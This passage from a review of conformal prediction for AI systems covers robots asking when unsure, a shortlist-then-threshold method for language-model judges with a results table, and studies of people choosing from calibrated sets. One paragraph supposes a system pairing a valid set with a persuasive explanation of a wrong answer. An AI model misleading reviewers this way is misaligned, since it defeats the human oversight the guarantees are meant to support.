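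The assumption is more reasonable for a robot's questions than for most reviewing. People who ask for a bowl know which one they meant, just as the peer reviewers knew what they wanted to say. A radiologist choosing between three reports has to work out which one is true. In the labelling experiments, people often chose wrongly even when the set contained the right answer.

The robot also acts without asking when only one option remains in the set. If that option is the metal bowl, nobody gets a chance to object. A team that used the same rule for documents would send out a document without review whenever the set contained only one candidate.

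Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. Campos and colleagues describe two extensions, one for teams of robots and one in which the model first reasons about its own plan, which gives smaller prediction sets. *LBAP* (2024) calls KnowNo "a basic baseline" and adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible.

### Shortlisting before deciding or escalating

Asking a person whenever two candidates remain can waste their time. If the model gives one candidate a probability of 0.75 and another 0.22, both may pass the threshold even though the first is much more probable. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage method that can still choose between them. It uses a language model to judge which of several responses people would prefer.

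The system first ranks the candidates and keeps the top k, where conformal calibration chooses k so that the shortlist contains the preferred response with probability at least 1 − α. It then looks at the margin between the two best scores in the shortlist. If the margin is above a second calibrated threshold, the system picks the leading response. Otherwise it abstains or passes the case on. With ε as the tolerated error rate within the shortlist, the guarantee for the cases it decides is

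P(the pick is the preferred response | the system decides) ≥ (1 − α)(1 − ε).

With both error rates at 10%, this is 81%. The guarantee holds with high probability over calibration sets, but besides exchangeability, it assumes that the shortlist doesn't miss the preferred response more often when the margin is large. Li and colleagues found that, in their data, misses became rarer as the margin grew.

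The shortlist matters because confidence becomes less reliable when a model has to spread its probability over many candidates. Li and colleagues measured how often a stricter confidence threshold led to lower agreement with people, which should never happen if confidence is informative. When Qwen2.5-72B judged summaries, this happened in 14% of threshold comparisons with five candidates and 34% with 20. If confidence were uninformative, the figure would be about 50%. Within the shortlist, it was only 2%, even when the shortlist was drawn from 20 candidates.

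The researchers tested the method on four collections of human preferences. The next table gives results for GPT-OSS-120B choosing among ten summaries, with a target agreement of 81%.

| Method | Cases decided | Agreement with people on those cases | Random splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide every case | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| One confidence threshold | 56% | 85% | 76% |
| Shortlist, then threshold | 70% | 89% | 97% |

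The last row is surprisingly good. Agreement of 89% on 70% of cases means about 62 right choices per 100 cases, more than the 58 the model got right when it decided every case. Abstaining can't add right choices, so the second stage must also have picked better responses. Both methods start from the same probabilities, so the gain is worth confirming on other data.

When one model abstained, Li and colleagues passed the case to a larger one. A chain of three models, ending with GPT-OSS-120B, decided 81% of the summary cases, and the largest model made only 29% of those decisions. A person could decide the remaining 19%, ideally with the shortlist in front of them, but the study didn't test this. People would probably be less accurate on these cases than on ordinary ones, because all three models had abstained on them.

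The human preferences in these tests are also incomplete. The original data contained people's comparisons between pairs of responses. Li and colleagues treated the response that people had preferred most often as the right answer and, where a question had too few candidates, added responses from other language models. They designed the prompts so that these additions wouldn't be better than the preferred response, but nobody compared them. The method may therefore have rejected some additions that people would have liked more.

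### Putting calibrated sets in front of people

The shape-counting study by Noorani and colleagues is the experiment with human participants that comes closest to testing generated answers, calibration and human choice together. But its sets contained numbers, which anyone can compare at a glance, and each trial had one right count.

Their general design also lets the system send a written message with each set. The calibration does not account for these messages, so the guarantee covers only the set. A system could show a set that includes the right answer next to a persuasive explanation of a wrong one. The guarantee protects reviewers of generated text much less, because they have to judge the writing itself.

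To adjust after each case, the method also requires the right answer, which is easy to supply for shape counts. For X-ray reports, the subject of *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), a specialist would have to decide which findings were correct. A hospital could do this for a sample of cases, but if it had specialists to check every report, it would have less need for the sets.
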